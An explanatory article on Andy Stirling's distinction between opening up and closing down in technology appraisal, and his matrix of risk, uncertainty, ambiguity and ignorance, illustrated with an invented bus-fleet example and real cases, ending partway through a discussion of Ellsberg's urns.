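# Opening up and closing down in technology appraisal: risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

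## What technology appraisal is and where the distinction came from

Technology appraisal means gathering and weighing knowledge to inform a decision about a technology. Examples include a safety assessment of a new pesticide, a cost comparison of power stations and a citizens' panel on genetically modified (GM) food. Governments and companies commission such studies before they license, fund, ban or buy something, and they usually want a single answer. Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, has questioned that demand since the 1990s. An appraisal can close a question down by reporting one recommendation without the assumptions behind it, or open it up by reporting how the best option changes under different reasonable assumptions.

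### A bus fleet as an example

Suppose a town council has to replace forty old diesel buses. The options are the courses of action it compares, such as buying new diesel, battery or hydrogen buses. The appraisal is everything the council does to learn about them, from the consultant's report to the public meeting. The commitment is the contract it signs. Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007), in *Empowering Designs*, define appraisal similarly, as the social processes that gather and produce knowledge for decisions and wider commitments. Because appraisal is separate from commitment, the report need not recommend any bus unconditionally, even though the council must eventually choose one.

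Framing is the set of choices that shape an appraisal before anyone has results. Asking which bus to buy, rather than how people should get to work, rules out trams and cycle lanes. The choice of baseline also matters, because battery buses look better against the old diesels in the depot than against new ones. The study probably includes exhaust fumes in the high street but may leave out pollution from a cobalt mine abroad. The council has to make such choices, and most of them are not mistakes, but two competent consultants who make them differently can agree on every fact and still recommend different buses.

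### The sum at the centre of risk analysis

The usual way to compare options with uncertain results is to multiply the probability of each outcome by its size and add up the products:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome, c is its size (in money, deaths or some other unit) and R is the expected value, the average result over many repetitions. In an invented example for the buses, the battery fleet has a 10% chance each year of a charger failure costing £200,000 and a 1% chance of a depot fire costing £5 million. Its expected loss is £20,000 plus £50,000, or £70,000 a year. The new diesel fleet has a 50% chance each year of engine trouble costing £100,000, so its expected loss is £50,000 a year, which makes diesel the better choice on this measure.

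The sum assumes a list of outcomes, each with a size and a probability, and changing either the list or the probabilities can change the answer. If a second engineer puts the chance of a depot fire at 0.4%, the battery fleet's expected loss falls to £40,000 and the ranking reverses. The ranking also reverses if the council keeps the first engineer's figure but adds a 20% chance of £150,000 in medical costs from diesel fumes, which raises the diesel fleet's expected loss to £80,000.

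Mathematicians have calculated expected values since the 17th century, but calling the result "risk" is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, an influential American report of 1975, and describes it as now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The entry also notes that the probabilities are rarely known. Dice and fair coins are the clear cases where they are. Elsewhere, treating the probabilities as known is a simplification, though often a very useful one. It is most reliable where there is a long record, as with the failure rate of a familiar component, and less reliable where experts must estimate how a new type of component will behave. The depot fire probably belongs to the second kind.

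### Experts and citizens

Risk assessment applies this reasoning to harms. Cost-benefit analysis adds the benefits, expresses both in money where possible, and discounts future gains and losses so that later ones count for less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, £1 million of damage fifty years from now counts as about £87,000. Stirling and colleagues call methods of this kind expert-analytic. Specialists break a complicated situation into a few elements, analyse each within a formal structure, and recombine them by a fixed rule into a single picture.

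These methods make quite different projects comparable, and other specialists can check the arithmetic. Stirling accepts them for airline safety statistics and the epidemiology of familiar diseases. But he and his colleagues argue that steps that look technical carry value judgements. In their example, traditional cost-benefit studies of large dams assessed one project without its alternatives, valued irrigated land above common land, and had difficulty pricing livelihoods that had never been part of a market.

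Participatory methods involve non-specialists. In a citizens' jury, one or two dozen members of the public hear and question witnesses over several days, deliberate and deliver a verdict. A consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology made well known from the late 1980s, gives a lay panel more control. After some preparation, the panel sets the questions, examines experts in public and writes a report that all its members can accept.

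Much of the debate in the 1990s and 2000s was about which of these two families to use. Public controversies had damaged the standing of official experts. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe before the government acknowledged, in 1996, a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness. The dispute over GM crops followed. In 2000, a House of Lords committee reported on the public's distrust of scientific institutions. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) calls this report a landmark. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued in 2003 that experts using conventional prediction tools could not deal with the critical questions of risk management, such as whether to evaluate a technology's aims as well as its consequences. Defenders of expert methods responded by appealing to "sound science", meaning decision rules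 they considered complete and unbiased.

Advocates of participation thought analysis covertly favoured the values of the powerful, while sceptics of participation doubted that lay people knew enough. A change of method seemed likely to resolve either complaint. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019) describe a "mushrooming" of participatory experiments around the world, with some successes, though many struggled to make science and technology more responsive or just.

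Stirling (2005), in *Opening up or closing down?*, argued that methods in both families can either hide or reveal their dependence on framing, and that this is neglected in both. A risk assessment can give one figure or a range of figures under rival assumptions, and a citizens' jury can issue a single verdict or record who dissented and why.

Framing can shape a jury's conclusions as much as a spreadsheet's, though in different ways. The bus council could recruit its jurors from passengers or from people who live beside the depot. It could ask them which bus is best or whether battery buses are acceptable. The briefing pack, the choice of witnesses and a facilitator who hurries jurors towards agreement can also affect the result. Stirling and colleagues list such influences next to the analyst's choices of discount rate, baseline and source of probabilities, and conclude that swapping one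 form of appraisal for another does not remove the problem. Their conclusion concerns what can happen in either form, and leaves open which one hides more of this influence in practice. A consensus conference may be under more pressure than most to hide it, because its panel has to finish with an agreed text.

### From Knight to Stirling

Stirling built his argument from older ideas, one of which comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He wanted to explain why firms make profits under competition. A firm can insure against a measurable chance of fire and treat the premium as a cost, so profit has to come from bearing uncertainty that cannot be measured. This gives "risk" a second technical meaning, a state of knowledge in which sound probabilities are available.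 Stirling uses the word in that sense when he sets risk beside uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. He takes from Knight a doubt about the probabilities used to calculate risk, which is separate from any doubt about which outcomes to include.

David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, is best known for a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, when society could still change its course, people know too little about its harms to justify a change. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling complain that many later writers cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of Collingridge's work, including his attack on what he called the justificationist model of decisions.

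On that model, a decision is rational only if the people making it can fully justify it. Collingridge thought this standard impossible to meet. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he assumed that people will often be wrong and asked how cheaply they could find and correct their errors. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". For the bus council, leasing ten battery buses has a low control cost, while rebuilding the depot around hydrogen has a high one. Genus and Stirling argue that when only a fully justified decision counts as rational, there is strong pressure to suppress doubts when giving advice.

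Collingridge's account of energy planning shows how acting on an assumption can create evidence for it. Planners forecast high growth in demand and fear a shortage above all, so they expand the existing supply. Consumers respond by using more, which makes the forecast look correct. The planners never compare energy efficiency fairly with expanding supply, because they define error as failing to meet the forecast demand. Genus and Stirling note that, in proposing remedies, Collingridge never explains how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, and that his preference for small, reversible steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that seem to need large and urgent ones.

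In *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, Brian Wynne (1992), who worked in science studies at Lancaster University, then added ignorance and indeterminacy to the familiar pair of risk and uncertainty. Looking back in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, Wynne (2019) describes ignorance as not knowing some of the key effects, and therefore not knowing which questions to ask. Indeterminacy arises when people stretch a finding beyond the limited conditions that produced it and forget that they have done so. For instance, a herbicide might pass its tests on the assumption that everyone who sprays it wears protective clothing, and then be used on farms where nobody does. Wynne credits Stirling with elaborating and improving these distinctions in 1997. Stirling's four conditions include ignorance but do not list indeterminacy separately.

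Some of this vocabulary soon reached official advice. The European Environment Agency drew its *Twelve late lessons* (2001) from a set of historical case studies that Stirling and Wynne helped to edit. The first lesson is to acknowledge and respond to ignorance, as well as uncertainty and risk, when appraising technology.

Stirling came to the subject through campaigning. According to an interview, *Challenging Power, Constructing Boundaries, and Confronting Anxieties* (Kattirtzi and Stirling, 2018), he worked for Greenpeace International until 1990, then moved to the science policy unit at Sussex because he admired its critical work on nuclear power, and later joined Greenpeace's board. This background is relevant because his two main bodies of evidence from the 1990s concern energy and GM crops, both subjects of Greenpeace campaigns. The first compared published studies of the health and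 environmental costs of electricity sources. The second, carried out with Sue Mayer and funded by the consumer-goods multinational Unilever, mapped how science advisers ranked different ways of growing crops. In both, the rankings varied widely between expert sources.

Stirling made the general argument in the next decade. His 2005 chapter set out the choice between opening up and closing down, and his 2007 working paper with Leach and others paired it with "broadening out", or widening the people, options, issues and methods that go into an appraisal. *"Opening up" and "closing down"* (Stirling 2008) gives the idea its fullest academic form. It separates appraisal from commitment and distinguishes three kinds of reason for conducting an appraisal in a particular way. A normative reason is that the process is right in itself, for example because it is democratic. A substantive reason is that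 it leads to better decisions. An instrumental reason is that it helps the sponsor get something they already want, such as public trust or cover for a choice. Stirling holds that analysis and participation are equally open to instrumental use. For example, a minister who wants cover can commission a cost-benefit study or a citizens' jury.

Stirling made the case to working scientists in *Keep it complex*, a 2010 comment in *Nature*. He wrote that expert committees spend hours negotiating a single interpretation when it would often be more accurate and more useful to accept that members differ and document why. He called the alternative "plural and conditional" advice, which presents several reasonable interpretations with the assumptions and values behind each. The studies of the 1990s are evidence that expert conclusions diverge, but the claim that advisers should report this divergence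 to decision-makers goes further and needs its own defence.

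## Opening up and closing down: how results are reported

Stirling's distinction applies to the last stage of an appraisal, when the appraisers report their findings. Stirling and colleagues hold that an appraisal closes down when it produces "unitary and prescriptive" advice. The appraisers single out one course of action, or a very small set, that looks best under the framing they happened to use, without exploring in any detail how much the result depends on that framing. An appraisal opens up when it produces "plural and conditional" advice. The appraisers then show systematically which reasonable courses of action look best under which framings, and how those framings relate to the different situations and interests of the people concerned.

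"Plural" refers to the several interpretations, and "conditional" to the assumptions attached to each. A list of five acceptable buses without reasons would be plural but not conditional. "Buy diesel, provided fuel stays below £1.60 a litre" would be conditional, but a council that expected higher fuel prices would not learn what to buy instead.

### One finding reported in two ways

In the invented bus example, the ranking of battery and diesel depended on which of two estimates the council accepted for the chance of a depot fire, and on whether it counted the medical costs of diesel fumes. If the hydrogen fleet has a 30% chance each year of a refuelling breakdown costing £400,000, its expected annual loss is £120,000.

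The consultant could write: "We recommend new diesel buses. Their expected loss is £50,000 a year, against £70,000 for battery buses and £120,000 for hydrogen." The arithmetic is correct. But the councillors would not learn that the consultant had used the higher fire estimate and left out the fumes, or that diesel comes first only if both choices stand. The same consultant could instead print this:

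| Chance of a depot fire | Medical costs of fumes | Battery | Diesel | Lowest expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Left out | £70,000 | £50,000 | Diesel |
| 0.4% | Left out | £40,000 | £50,000 | Battery |
| 1% | Counted | £70,000 | £80,000 | Battery |
| 0.4% | Counted | £40,000 | £80,000 | Battery |

A little algebra shortens the advice. If p is the yearly chance of a fire, the battery fleet's expected loss is £20,000 + £5,000,000p. That equals diesel's £50,000 when p is 0.6%, and diesel's £80,000 when p is 1.2%. So the consultant can write that diesel is cheaper than batteries if the chance of a fire is above 0.6%, or above 1.2% if the council counts medical costs, and that hydrogen is the most expensive option as long as the chance is below 2%. This is about as long as the closed version.

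Battery buses do better in three of the four rows, but that count would matter only if the rows were equally plausible, and the table doesn't show that they are. A better-informed engineer might settle the fire estimate, but it is up to the councillors to decide whether a bus budget should include other people's medical costs.

Ely, Van Zwanenberg and Stirling (2014), in *Broadening out and opening up technology assessment*, describe open advice in the same form. Advisers report that option B is preferable under one value judgement and option C under another, rather than recommending a single option, and they leave the choice between the judgements to politics. Ely and his co-authors deny that this makes every option acceptable. Advisers can still reject an option that does badly under every set of assumptions they tried, as hydrogen does here, and they have better grounds for rejecting it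 than if they had tried only one set.

### Breadth of inputs

Broadening out changes the inputs to an appraisal and opening up changes its outputs, though people often ask for both together. The bus council could invite cyclists, consider trams and hire an epidemiologist, but still publish one unconditional recommendation. There are therefore four possible combinations of broad or narrow inputs with open or closed outputs.

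The conventional treatment of poor soils in Africa, as Stirling and colleagues describe it, is an example of narrow and closed appraisal. Specialists test the soil, work out how much nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium it lacks, and issue one fertiliser recommendation for a large area. Farmers know that fertility varies within a field, but the specialists don't ask them, and the recommendation doesn't account for the variation.

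The table above is an example of a narrow and open appraisal. It rests on one consultant's work, three kinds of bus and a single measure, money, but it shows exactly where the ranking changes. Analysts call this a sensitivity analysis, in which they change an assumption to see whether the answer changes.

A 1999 workshop on protecting West African forests combined broad participation with closed reporting. The campaign group Conservation International brought together nearly 200 scientists, officials and charity staff from six countries for five days, and they produced agreed maps of priority areas. Stirling and colleagues report that participants had argued heatedly, inside the groups and outside the sessions, and that the agreed record left these arguments out. The example is imperfect because the workshop's question was fairly narrow. The organisers had built it around "hotspots", areas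 rich in threatened species, and had put biology and human "threats" into separate streams.

Some appraisals are both broad and open. In 2006 the charity Practical Action and two British partners held a three-day meeting in Harare on whether nanotechnology could help to halve the number of people without clean water. Zimbabwean scientists and officials took part, along with members of two local communities. They spent a day on the causes of the water problem and compared nanofilters with wells, pumps, boiling and water divining. According to Ely and colleagues, the participants agreed after two days that existing technologies could solve every real problem of water quality. Their report also listed unresolved questions, such as the conditions under which nanotechnology might be worth combining with something else. A Kenyan project compared nine ways for maize farmers to respond to climate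 change. It used multicriteria mapping, an interview method that keeps each participant's ranking separate, and published the rankings of different groups side by side.

Some exercises don't fit neatly into one category. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development ran from 2003 to 2008, cost about $15 million and involved some 900 people across 110 countries. It offered options for action instead of a single recommendation and discussed minority views. But its sponsors had hoped for a global consensus. Participants reached none on GM crops, and some from the private sector withdrew. Ely and colleagues think the assessment missed a chance at that point to lay out the reasoning behind the rival positions. Stirling is one of those colleagues, so these classifications come from people who favour openness.

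Breadth and openness tend to go together, since a wider group usually brings a wider range of conclusions. Breadth also makes either kind of report harder to write. Fuchs (2024), in *Unlocking participation*, a doctoral thesis on how these processes work in practice, quotes a warning from Stirling's 2008 article. If a broad appraisal opens up, its authors have to handle many complicated findings, and if it closes down, they can expect a dispute about why they closed it where they did.

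### Participation and decisions

A citizens' jury that has to return one verdict closes down appraisal in the same sense as the consultant who recommends diesel, even if the jury considers a broad range of inputs. Stirling (2012) argues in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that organisers who invite the public in and then press for consensus can shut out real participation as effectively as a narrow risk assessment does.

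Participation can also open up. From 1996 the International HIV/AIDS Alliance and its partners asked people in developing countries to work out what made them vulnerable to infection, using maps, rankings and discussion groups. The facilitators aired and compared the views of different groups within a community rather than trying to establish one "community view". Stirling and colleagues cite this as a case of opening up. They also place a range of methods on a chart of breadth against openness, with expert and participatory methods scattered across all of it. The chart is a sketch based on their own judgement rather than measurements, but it fits the examples.

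A plural report can still lead to a single decision, though open advice is often mistaken for indecision. The councillors read the table, agree that medical costs ought to count, accept the lower fire estimate and sign a contract for forty battery buses. The contract is as binding as one signed after a one-line recommendation. But the councillors cannot say that the consultant's figures left them no choice, and a resident who thinks the bus budget should cover only buses knows that they are responsible for counting medical costs.

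Stirling and colleagues accept that shortage of time or money can justify a narrower and more closed appraisal. They object to officials who defend a decision by appealing to the appraisal's objectivity, as if framing had played no part. Fuchs reads the 2008 article as saying that advisers should open the question up first and somebody should close it afterwards. Critics reply that this causes delay, an objection that concerns the effects of open advice and doesn't challenge the definition.

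### Why sponsors want one answer

Advisers sometimes leave out the conditions because they are in a hurry or nobody asked for them. Stirling's own explanation draws on the normative, substantive and instrumental reasons for an appraisal, a division that builds on work by Daniel Fiorino around 1990.

The normative concern is with good process, and what counts as good varies with the method. To an analyst, a good process is rigorous and based on sound evidence, while to the organiser of a public meeting, it lets everyone affected speak on fair terms.

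Substantive and instrumental reasons both concern results. A sponsor with substantive reasons wants the best result by standards that people can defend in public, such as health, while one with instrumental reasons has already chosen the result. Stirling counts opposition to a technology as instrumental too, so a campaign group that commissions a study to stop the diesel contract has the same kind of reason as a dealer who commissions one to win it.

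In practice, substantive and instrumental reasons for an appraisal are hard to tell apart, because nearly every sponsor claims to be serving health or prosperity. One rough check is whether the sponsor would accept a different answer. Stirling and colleagues concede that the same exercise can look normative, substantive or instrumental to different people. They ask the people running an appraisal to state which kind of reason comes first.

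The route from an instrumental reason to closing down is short. A council leader who has promised the contract to a diesel dealer has no use for a table in which diesel wins one row out of four. A single recommendation from an independent consultant is worth a good deal more. Stirling distinguishes two things that such a leader might want from it:

- **Strong justification** is support for one favoured decision. The leader wants diesel, so the report has to recommend diesel.
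- **Weak justification** is support for whatever the council decides. The leader does not mind which bus wins but wants to be able to say, if a depot burns down, that the council followed expert advice.

Strong and weak justification put different pressures on the consultant. Strong justification requires somebody to choose a framing that produces the favoured result, for example by leaving fumes out of the calculation. Weak justification requires only a clear answer from a respectable source, and the consultant may reach it honestly. Weak justification is probably more common, since officials must account for many decisions in which they have no favourite. It is also harder to detect, because nobody has pushed for a particular result. Stirling points out that a jury's verdict can supply either kind as well as a consultant's report can.

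Stirling and colleagues define closing down partly by its motive. They write that its aim is to assist "incumbent policy actors", or perhaps some other sectional interest, by justifying what they do. But a committee can close a question down because it is tired, without serving anyone, and a company that wants to delay a ban might gladly pay for open advice because it contains doubts. Readers can check whether a report gives the conditions behind its recommendation, but they can seldom check why those conditions were left out. The definition works better if it refers only to the output and treats instrumental pressure as one possible cause.

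### A jury in Andhra Pradesh

Observers disagreed completely about how to class Prajateerpu (Telugu for "people's verdict"), a citizens' jury that met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in the summer of 2001. The state government's Vision 2020 plan, supported by the World Bank and British aid, was for a competitive commercial agriculture in which GM crops would play a key part. The jury's convenors, who included an Indian organisation called the Deccan Development Society and two British research institutes, thought poor farmers had had no voice in the plan.

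The convenors chose 19 jurors, mostly women and mostly Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste order) or members of indigenous groups. According to *The people's vision* (2008), the jurors considered three scenarios for the future of farming and questioned 13 witnesses over four days. The scenarios were Vision 2020, the export of organic crops, and local self-reliance. The witnesses included state officials and the biotechnology company Monsanto. A panel of five, including a retired Supreme Court judge, oversaw the procedure.

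India Together's *Prajateerpu* (2001) reproduces the verdict, which lists what the jurors desire and what they oppose. They opposed GM crops, naming vitamin A rice and Bt cotton, which is engineered to resist insects. They also opposed contract farming, machinery that replaces labour, and the plan to cut the share of people living off the land from 70% to 40%. The text gives no vote count or minority view. It does attach a condition to one item, farming without loans, which the jurors wanted so long as they had enough livestock and water. It gives no condition under which they would accept GM crops, such as being able to save and replant the seed.

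By this definition, the output was closed. The inputs were mixed, because the scenarios and witnesses covered a wide range while the convenors had deliberately drawn the jurors from groups that official planning had ignored. According to Stirling and colleagues, some observers called the exercise narrow and closed, and others called it broad and open. British and Indian officials, some witnesses and the directors of both British institutes said the process was rigged and called for the report to be withdrawn.

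Scoones and Thompson (2002), in *Participatory Processes for Policy Change*, describe the online debate that followed as a battle over whether anyone could trust a participatory verdict and where research ends and advocacy begins. John Gaventa, a researcher on participation, defended the jury. In their summary, he attacked a "mythology of neutrality" and wanted people to judge such events by the dialogue and practical results they produce. His argument responds to the complaint about biased inputs, which concerned who the jurors were and who had picked them, but it does not address the missing dissent, which made the output closed.

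Much of the disagreement arises because one side was describing the jury's effect on public debate and the other the document it produced. Vision 2020 had been the only official future on offer. When nineteen poor farmers rejected it in front of the international press, they opened the public debate to a second possible future. The document they signed was still a single set of demands. Stirling and colleagues, two of whom wrote up the online debate, credit the jury with opening a debate that had been closed, but think its organisers would have done better to set out the different strands of argument than to aim for one verdict.

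Two closed reports that contradict each other can open up a debate, provided that people consider both. An open report also explains why the conclusions differ, which readers of two closed reports have to work out for themselves.

### Two British committees

Stirling cites two official British bodies as evidence that plural and conditional advice is practical. He sat on the panel of one, the GM Science Review, which reported to the government in 2003. The review explicitly discussed uncertainties, gaps in knowledge and disagreements, and observers described its result as "neither a red nor a green light" for GM technology. In his account, supporters and critics of GM crops worked together better than usual because neither side risked losing everything over a single wording. However, the panel's minutes record covert attempts to damage the career of one member, Stirling himself. By 2010 nobody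 had repeated the exercise.

This is the recollection of a participant who had a theory to support. It is good evidence that a panel of entrenched opponents can publish their disagreement. It is weaker evidence of fully conditional advice, because "neither a red nor a green light" does not specify which crop a minister should permit under which assumptions.

The other body is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates. Its reports give the contrasting recommendations of individual members and explain why they differ, and Stirling asks why science advice does not normally work like this. The committee is a particularly clear answer to the charge of indecision, because its members disagree in public but still vote on a single interest rate at every meeting.

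But a central bank has an easier task than a panel on GM crops. The government sets the committee's inflation target, so members argue mostly about forecasts and how strongly to respond to them. They choose a single number, which they can change at the next meeting if it turns out badly. Members of the GM panel could disagree about which harms mattered, and their review was a single event. The committee also makes the decision itself, whereas the panel only advised. The Bank's practice therefore shows that a committee can publish dissent and still make a firm decision when its members share an aim. It is less certain that this would work as well when they don't, and the GM Science Review is only one case.

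### A matter of degree

Most reports fall somewhere between opening up and closing down. Stirling's terms suggest only two categories, though even his definition of closing down allows for "a very small sub-set" of options. Fuchs reviews several writers who have argued that the distinction is a matter of degree. Urueña, Rodríguez and Ibarra, who study forecasts and visions of the future, treat openness and closure as the ends of a gradient. An exercise can be open to different degrees in its methods and its purposes. The Bank's committee, for example, is open about the interest rate but closed about the target.

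Walker and Shove observe that every opening is also a closure, a point that van Mierlo, Beers and Hoes take up in their work on innovation in companies. The bus table, for example, varies two assumptions and leaves the others fixed and unstated, including the price of electricity, the size of the fleet and the idea that the town needs buses. Varying ten assumptions with two values each would give 1,024 rows, more than any councillor would read. Somebody has to choose which framings to show, and that choice is itself a framing. Stirling's definition allows for this, since advisers need to report only "reasonable" alternatives and someone must decide which those are.

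This rules out a completely open appraisal, but some appraisals are still more open than others because some omissions matter more. Ely and colleagues ask advisers to report the "most salient axes of sensitivity", meaning the assumptions that most change the result. If the chance of a charger failure is 12% instead of 10%, the battery fleet's expected loss rises by £4,000 and the winner stays the same in all four rows. The consultant can leave that out with little harm, but leaving out the fumes would hide a change in which option wins.

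A consultant could also fake openness by printing twenty rows that vary charger failures, tyre prices and drivers' overtime, with diesel winning in every row, and never mentioning fumes. The table would look far more open than the one with four rows, but the councillors would learn less from it. The number of scenarios is therefore a poor measure of a report's openness. A better test is whether a reader who rejects one of the report's main assumptions can find out what would follow.

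Advisers can test whether an assumption changes the ranking only if someone has thought of it, and the people who choose the assumptions may have an interest in the result. Broader inputs help because a cyclist or a nurse might raise a framing that a bus engineer would not. Advisers can also state who chose the framings, which ones they dropped, and why, so that outsiders can object to the selection as well as the result.

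## The matrix: risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Stirling's matrix separates different kinds of gaps in knowledge. In the bus example, more tests on chargers might show how likely a depot fire is, but not whether the bus budget should cover medical costs. Stirling uses the matrix to argue that methods suited to one kind of gap give misleading answers when appraisers apply them to another.

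### Two axes and four conditions

The matrix takes its axes from the central calculation in risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by its size. One axis is knowledge about probabilities, and the other is knowledge about possibilities, meaning what could happen and how people should describe and measure it. Knowledge on each axis is either unproblematic or problematic, which gives four conditions that Stirling collectively calls incertitude. The table lists the methods Stirling assigned to each condition in the 2010 version, published in *Nature*.

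| Condition | Probabilities | Possibilities | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Unproblematic | Unproblematic | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, optimising models, expert consensus, aggregated beliefs |
| Uncertainty | Problematic | Unproblematic | Interval analysis, scenarios, sensitivity testing, decision rules, evaluative judgement |
| Ambiguity | Unproblematic | Problematic | Multicriteria mapping, interactive modelling, participatory deliberation, focus and dissensus groups, Q-method, repertory grid |
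| Ignorance | Problematic | Problematic | Monitoring and surveillance, reversibility, flexibility, adaptability, resilience, robustness, diversity |

Under risk in the strict sense, people agree on the possible outcomes and have a sound basis for their probabilities. Stirling (2003), in *The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal*, gives routine floods as an example. A river authority with a century of water-level records can estimate how often the river will overflow. Under strict uncertainty, people agree on the outcomes but have no definitive basis for the probabilities. Stirling's example is floods under climate change. The authority still knows what a flood is, but its records come from a climate that no longer exists. According to Stirling's *Opening Up Scientific Incertitude* (2012), risk is typical of engineered components and frequent incidents in familiar settings, while uncertainty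 is typical of rare events, human behaviour and open systems that keep changing.

Ambiguity is disagreement about how to define, divide, measure, compare or value outcomes, and it can concern outcomes that are certain or already past. Two farmers may both be sure that pollen from a GM crop will reach the organic field next door but disagree about whether that is harm. Under ignorance, people know neither the probabilities nor the full list of possible outcomes. The engineers who first put chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators could not have estimated the probability of damage to the ozone layer, because nobody had thought of it as a possible outcome.

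Appraisers aggregate beliefs by pooling several experts' probabilities into one figure. In interval analysis, they carry a range of values through a calculation instead of a single number. Participants in a Q-method study sort statements by how far they agree with them, and the analyst looks for shared patterns. In a repertory grid interview, people explain how two things are alike and how a third differs, which reveals the criteria they actually use. Apart from monitoring, the entries under ignorance are properties to look for in a decision, such as whether anyone could reverse it, because nobody can analyse an outcome that nobody has thought of.

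Stirling says the main practical difference is that the methods outside the risk cell discourage a single definitive answer. He placed scenarios under uncertainty in 2010 but under ambiguity in his 2012 slides. Both placements make sense, because a scenario can explore an event of unknown probability or a rival idea of a good future. Appraisers can therefore use the matrix to find possible methods, but they cannot choose a method from the condition alone.

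### Radioactive waste in all four cells

Stirling and colleagues warn that the four conditions are neither discrete nor mutually exclusive, and usually occur together in varying degrees. The burial of radioactive waste, the subject of Stirling's 2003 paper for Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, is a good example. In *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, Stirling (2016) calls the scheme a heuristic and "not a taxonomy", and treats the names as secondary.

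Suppose a country plans to carry spent nuclear fuel by train to a site where it will be buried deep underground. The possibility of derailment is close to risk in the strict sense, because decades of accident records give a sound basis for estimating how often a train will derail.

It is harder to say whether radioactive material will leak into groundwater within 10,000 years. The outcome is clear enough, and geologists can model the rock, but they have no 10,000-year-old store to check the model against. Estimates of the chance that people will accidentally dig into the store, long after they have forgotten what it is, have the same problem, so both cases belong mainly to uncertainty.

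Stirling also lists disputes that better geology would not settle, which are cases of ambiguity. People disagree about how to weigh radiation doses to workers against doses to the public, and about what people today owe to later generations. They even disagree about whether closing nuclear power stations counts as a way of managing waste. A campaigner who thinks it does will compare different options from an operator who thinks it doesn't, even if both accept the same groundwater model. Finally, the store might fail through a mechanism nobody has modelled, which is a case of ignorance.

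Even the train journey does not fit in one cell of the matrix. Accident records provide little information about sabotage, and residents along the line may want the appraisal to count their fear as a harm. Placing each question in the matrix is therefore more useful than placing the whole technology.

### Knight's and Keynes's reasons

The distinction between risk and uncertainty is the oldest in the matrix and has the most critics. Knight based it on whether people can group similar cases. An insurer can count the fires in ten thousand warehouses, but the founder of a new kind of business has to act on an opinion, because the situation is "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar cases to count.

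Knight qualified his distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty more than people who cite him usually mention. He wrote that it does not affect how people act when only a single case is at stake. He accepted that people can put a number on a unique event, as the founder does by turning an opinion into something like "three chances in five" and treating it like any other odds. He also thought the distinction was not absolute, since one person's errors of judgement tend to cancel out over many decisions.

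John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921. He understood probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and argued that many such relations have no numerical value and that some cannot even be ranked as more or less probable than others. In 1937 he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. Keynes also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. A coin that has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses and a coin nobody has tossed may both get a probability of one half, but far more evidence supports the first figure.

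Knight's uncertainty may also be wider than Stirling's, which assumes agreement on the possible outcomes. Townsend (2024) reads Knight's true uncertainty as a question about what is possible. Knight mentioned events so revolutionary that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement. In Stirling's matrix, these would fall under ignorance.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises as evidence comes in. Around 1930, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently argued that a consistent person's choices reveal such degrees of belief even where there are no statistics. If they are right, strict uncertainty disappears, at least for one person making a decision.

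Their argument uses bets. Suppose a toxicologist says that there is no basis for a probability that a new crop spray will prove harmful. A bookmaker asks her to name the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £100 if it does. She says £30. For a ticket that pays £100 if the spray proves harmless, she says £60. The bookmaker buys both tickets from her for £90 and collects £100 whatever happens. If her prices had added up to £110, he would have sold her both and made £10. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to £100, so she has to treat the chance of harm as, say, 30% and the chance of no harm as 70%.

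In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage based the argument on general rules of rational preference instead of bets with a bookmaker. He proved that anyone whose choices obey seven postulates acts as if they had one definite set of probabilities and maximised expected utility, the average value to them of the possible results. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne (2018) report in *Towards inclusive social appraisal* that Bayesians conclude subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes. Bayesians apply it to gaps in knowledge as well as natural variation.

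Stirling has several times supported the uncertainty cell by quoting de Finetti's remark that probability "does not exist". De Finetti meant that objective probability does not exist anywhere, even for dice, and that every probability is somebody's degree of belief. The remark therefore applies equally to routine floods and to floods under climate change, and it undermines the distinction Stirling draws between risk and uncertainty.

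### Ellsberg's urns

The best-known counter-case comes from Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the American research institute RAND who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. People choose between bets A and B, and then between bets C and D:

| Bet | If red | If black | If yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
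| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. In both cases, they choose the bet with known odds, since A wins on exactly 30 balls and D on exactly 60. But no set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers A to B must think red is more likely than black. Yellow pays the same under C and D, so someone who prefers D to C must think black is more likely than red. This pattern violates Savage's postulates, under which a result that two bets share should not affect the choice between them.

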